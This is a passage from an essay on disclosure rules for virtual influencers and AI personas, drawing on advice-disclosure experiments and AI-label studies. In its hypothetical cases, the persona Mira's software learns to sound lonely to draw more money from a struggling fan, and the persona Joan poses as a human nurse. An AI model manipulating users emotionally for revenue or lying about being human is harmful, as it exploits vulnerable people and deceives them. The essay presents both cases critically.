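### Whether disclosure makes advisers push harder

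Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the people who make it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make biased advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some of them estimated the value of coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and received written advice from other students who had examined it closely.

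The estimators earned more if they accurately estimated the money in the jars, which averaged $18.16. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, but others earned more if the estimate was too high. Only some estimators saw a note under the advice disclosing this conflict.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
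| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure raised conflicted advisers' average advice by $4. An estimator who read the warning would have had to subtract an extra $4 just to be as well informed as one who had not, and Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little. They suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they feel morally licensed by having given fair warning, or because they want to offset the discount they expect.

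The coin experiment's finding applies better to disclosing payment and ownership than to disclosing that a persona is artificial. Being computer-made does not itself give anyone a motive to mislead, so an AI label does not disclose a conflict of interest. The persona's operator might still reason that fans who know she is a machine can protect themselves, but the experiment did not test that.

The effect of disclosure also depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked people to estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When advisers had no choice about their conflicted pay, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, advisers could choose honest incentives instead. Of those who would have to disclose their choice,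 33% took the conflicted pay, compared with 63% of those who would not. Disclosure lowered average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8.

A VTuber can turn down a sponsor such as a noodle company, so mandatory disclosure might lead her to refuse sponsors she would be embarrassed to name. A character created to promote a browser doesn't have that choice, because the browser company owns her. The first of these two experiments is therefore the closer comparison for her, and disclosure might encourage her writers to exaggerate more.

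In a third experiment, 23% of advisers accepted the conflict when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was mandatory, a difference that could easily be chance. Without any disclosure, 39% accepted it. But the researchers told people whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. On Instagram, a missing label looks the same whether or not an influencer has something to hide, so voluntary disclosure would probably work less well there.

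In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that other experiments that found benefits from disclosure made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas a biased doctor can usually say, and believe, that the advice was sound. Virtual influencers are unusual because disclosure can make some of their lies obvious. Once followers know that an influencer has no skin, nobody can plausibly defend her claim that a cream softened it. Her general praise for the cream is easier to defend, so disclosure should discourage false testimonials more than exaggeration.

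Disclosure may also put pressure on the audience. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that it could reduce people's trust in advice while making them feel obliged to follow it for the adviser's benefit. A fan who learns that a VTuber earns money from each sale might buy to help them. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Superchats are public and immediate, so these findings suggest that platforms should display payment labels themselves and let fans pay privately.

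### Personas without a label

Labelling some content may also make unlabelled content more believable, as *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found with warnings on news headlines. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the same idea with AI-generated pictures. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, mostly about politics, six of which contained AI-made or AI-altered images. For two-thirds of the participants, three of those six were labelled.

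*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe that the events shown had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations. When only some images were labelled, the unlabelled ones seemed slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large. Labels on AI-generated images also reduced belief in the accompanying posts, even when the claims were true.

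As a rough calculation, if labelling an artificial post reduces people's error about that post by five units but adds one unit to their error about each unlabelled artificial post, labelling does more good than harm when there are fewer than five unlabelled artificial posts for each labelled one. Labels would therefore have to reach more than a sixth of artificial posts. The real threshold could be quite different, because the side effect probably depends on how many labels people see, and these experiments used news pictures rather than influencers whom people follow for months.

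On these figures, the side effect is a better reason to label widely than not to label at all. It is also a reason not to exempt virtual influencers that artists modelled by hand.

### Three imagined personas

Mira is an artificial idol who says so in every stream. She has no sponsors, and her company's name is always on the screen. Her software has learned that people send more money when she sounds lonely just before the end of a stream, so she now sounds lonely every night. Leila, the fan who borrows from her brother to pay for superchats, knows all about the company and still cannot stop.

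The usual disclosures have therefore done nothing to protect Leila. They also don't tell Mira's fans that the company adjusts her sadness to raise its income, which the fans are entitled to know. Disclosing this might put some people off, as the instructions did in the British chatbot experiment, but Leila has already tried to stop and failed. The main wrong is the design, which exploits people who understand that Mira is a machine. To prevent this exploitation, a regulator would have to restrict the design or the spending.

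The next persona is Pip, an AI-run cartoon otter whose developer secretly sells it to a gambling company. For a year the new owner changes nothing, so the AI label is still accurate and there are no advertisements to disclose. Nobody is measurably worse off, so the argument from protection gives little reason to tell the fans until the company starts steering them towards its casino.

The argument from respect gives a reason to tell Pip's fans about the sale on the day it happens. Most of Neuro-sama's paying fans said that supporting her developer was one of their main reasons for paying. If Pip's fans are similar, they are now sending gifts to a gambling company while thinking of a programmer they like. Film studios also change hands without telling cinema-goers, but it matters more who receives a superchat because, unlike a cinema ticket, it is partly a gift. The duty could be limited to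 cases where someone new controls the persona or receives the money, which would exclude ordinary share trading.

Joan is a photorealistic AI whose followers believe she is a retired nurse. She sells nothing, and all her advice is good. If she were labelled as an AI, her followers might trust her less, and one of them might ignore her advice to have a lump examined. The argument from protection therefore favours keeping the secret in her case. The argument from respect still favours disclosure, because her followers trust her on the basis of a forty-year nursing career she never had.

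The thought experiment assumes that Joan's advice is reliably good. On that assumption, a follower whose cancer was caught early because of it might well be grateful for the lie, and if disclosure really would lead to deaths, most people would probably think that saving those lives mattered more. But real followers have to judge the advice partly by its source, and Joan's operator has given them a false one. The operator could also keep much of Joan's credibility honestly by having real nurses check her advice and telling followers so.

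People who agree not to know may be an exception. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, that lying to a competent, innocent person can respect her autonomy. A health service could announce that some of its presenters are AI and let users choose whether to find out which. Someone who chose not to find out would have little to complain about, but Joan's followers never had that choice.

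### Naming the company behind the persona

An operator disclosure could be one line on a persona's page, such as "Fernwood, which sells face cream, owns this character and writes her posts". It would name the responsible company without naming the performer. Operator disclosure answers several objections that artificiality disclosure does not.

Disclosing who owns a synthetic persona and what the owner sells could tell fans something new even if they already know the character is an AI. It need not spoil the fiction, just as a publisher's name doesn't spoil a novel. The rule could cover every synthetic persona that takes money, including those modelled by hand, so nobody would have to determine how much of a face came from generative AI. It would also cover a human-voiced VTuber's unsponsored streams. The European sweep of influencers, which checked whether they gave company details, is a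 partial precedent.

Independent performers need different treatment because they are their own operators. Their pages could say "An independent performer runs this channel", while the platform privately holds a name and address for regulators. Platforms that pay performers already need to know whom they are paying. Solo developers of AI personas could have the same protection, since they may also receive threats. Performers' safety would depend on how well the platform protects its records, but fans would learn the important fact, that no company controls the channel, without learning where the performer lives.

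A company's name can also be useless to fans, for example if "Bluebird Media Ltd" is a shell that a supplement maker set up last month. The rule would have to require the name of the firm ultimately in control and a brief description of its business. Even then, the persona's writers might feel entitled to exaggerate once ownership is disclosed, because it is a conflict of interest they cannot avoid. The British chatbot experiment is encouraging, but its disclosure covered much more than a company's name.

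Disclosing who operates a photorealistic influencer does not replace a label saying that the influencer is artificial. Human models also have agencies and write posts for face cream companies, so a follower could read the company's name and still believe that the woman in the pictures is real.

### Other tools for other harms

Several of the harms do not come from missing information, so rules other than disclosure may address them better. The evidence for those other rules is mostly indirect.

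| Tool | Harm it could reach | Evidence or precedent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Ruinous payments | YouTube's limit of $2,000 a week | People who spend little but cannot stop watching |
| Cooling-off period | Impulsive or pressured payments | Less pressure when people can change their minds | Planned overspending |
| Age limit | Children's spending | China's 2022 ban on minors tipping livestreamers | Vulnerable adults |
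| Ban on false claims of experience | Misleading testimonials | Existing law on deceptive advertising | Honest but biased praise |
| Notice before a shutdown | Shock and confusion | Kiryu Coco's farewell compared with Rushia's dismissal | The loss itself |

A spending cap has to be low to help most people in trouble. Leila sends $600 a month, or about $138 a week, which is far below YouTube's limit. A cap low enough to stop her would also stop Hana, the anaesthetist who can easily afford the same amount. A limit that fans set for themselves would avoid this problem if they had to wait a week to raise it. Leila keeps deleting her card details and entering them again, so a delay might help her stick to her better intentions.

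Cooling-off periods already exist for other kinds of sales. European consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and Americans have three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. A superchat is harder to refund fairly, because the performer may already have read out the message. The platform could hold large payments for a day before passing them on, and let the sender cancel privately. Some viewers would abuse this to get attention for free, so the platform might have to limit cancellations. In experiments on advice, people felt less pressure when they could change their minds. This suggests that a delay would help, though the experiments didn't involve gifts to performers.

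One argument for age limits is that, according to FTC staff, research suggests disclosure does not work for younger children. Banning minors from paying would interfere less with their lives than banning them from watching. But the surveys linking loneliness to attachment among teenagers do not show that either ban would make them less lonely. Strict age checks would also require many adults to identify themselves to watch an animated character.

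A ban on false claims of experience would deal with one harm more directly than a label. People who knew that the virtual influencer Rico was computer-made still rated him as fairly able to taste, so labels evidently leave some of these claims believable. Regulators already have a basis for acting under existing rules on deceptive advertising, and cases should be easy to prove when a character with no body describes how a lipstick feels. A similar rule could forbid a persona from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, while still allowing fictional backstories, such as a VTuber's claim to come from Atlantis.

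Advance notice of a shutdown would help fans whom a label could not, because they would grieve even if they knew exactly what the persona was. The contrast between Coco's fans and Rushia's is weak evidence that a chance to say goodbye makes the loss easier. A rule requiring notice would need exceptions for misconduct, danger and illness, since nobody should have to keep performing for the audience's sake. The owner of an AI persona would rarely need those exceptions, and could usually afford to keep the persona running for a few more weeks.
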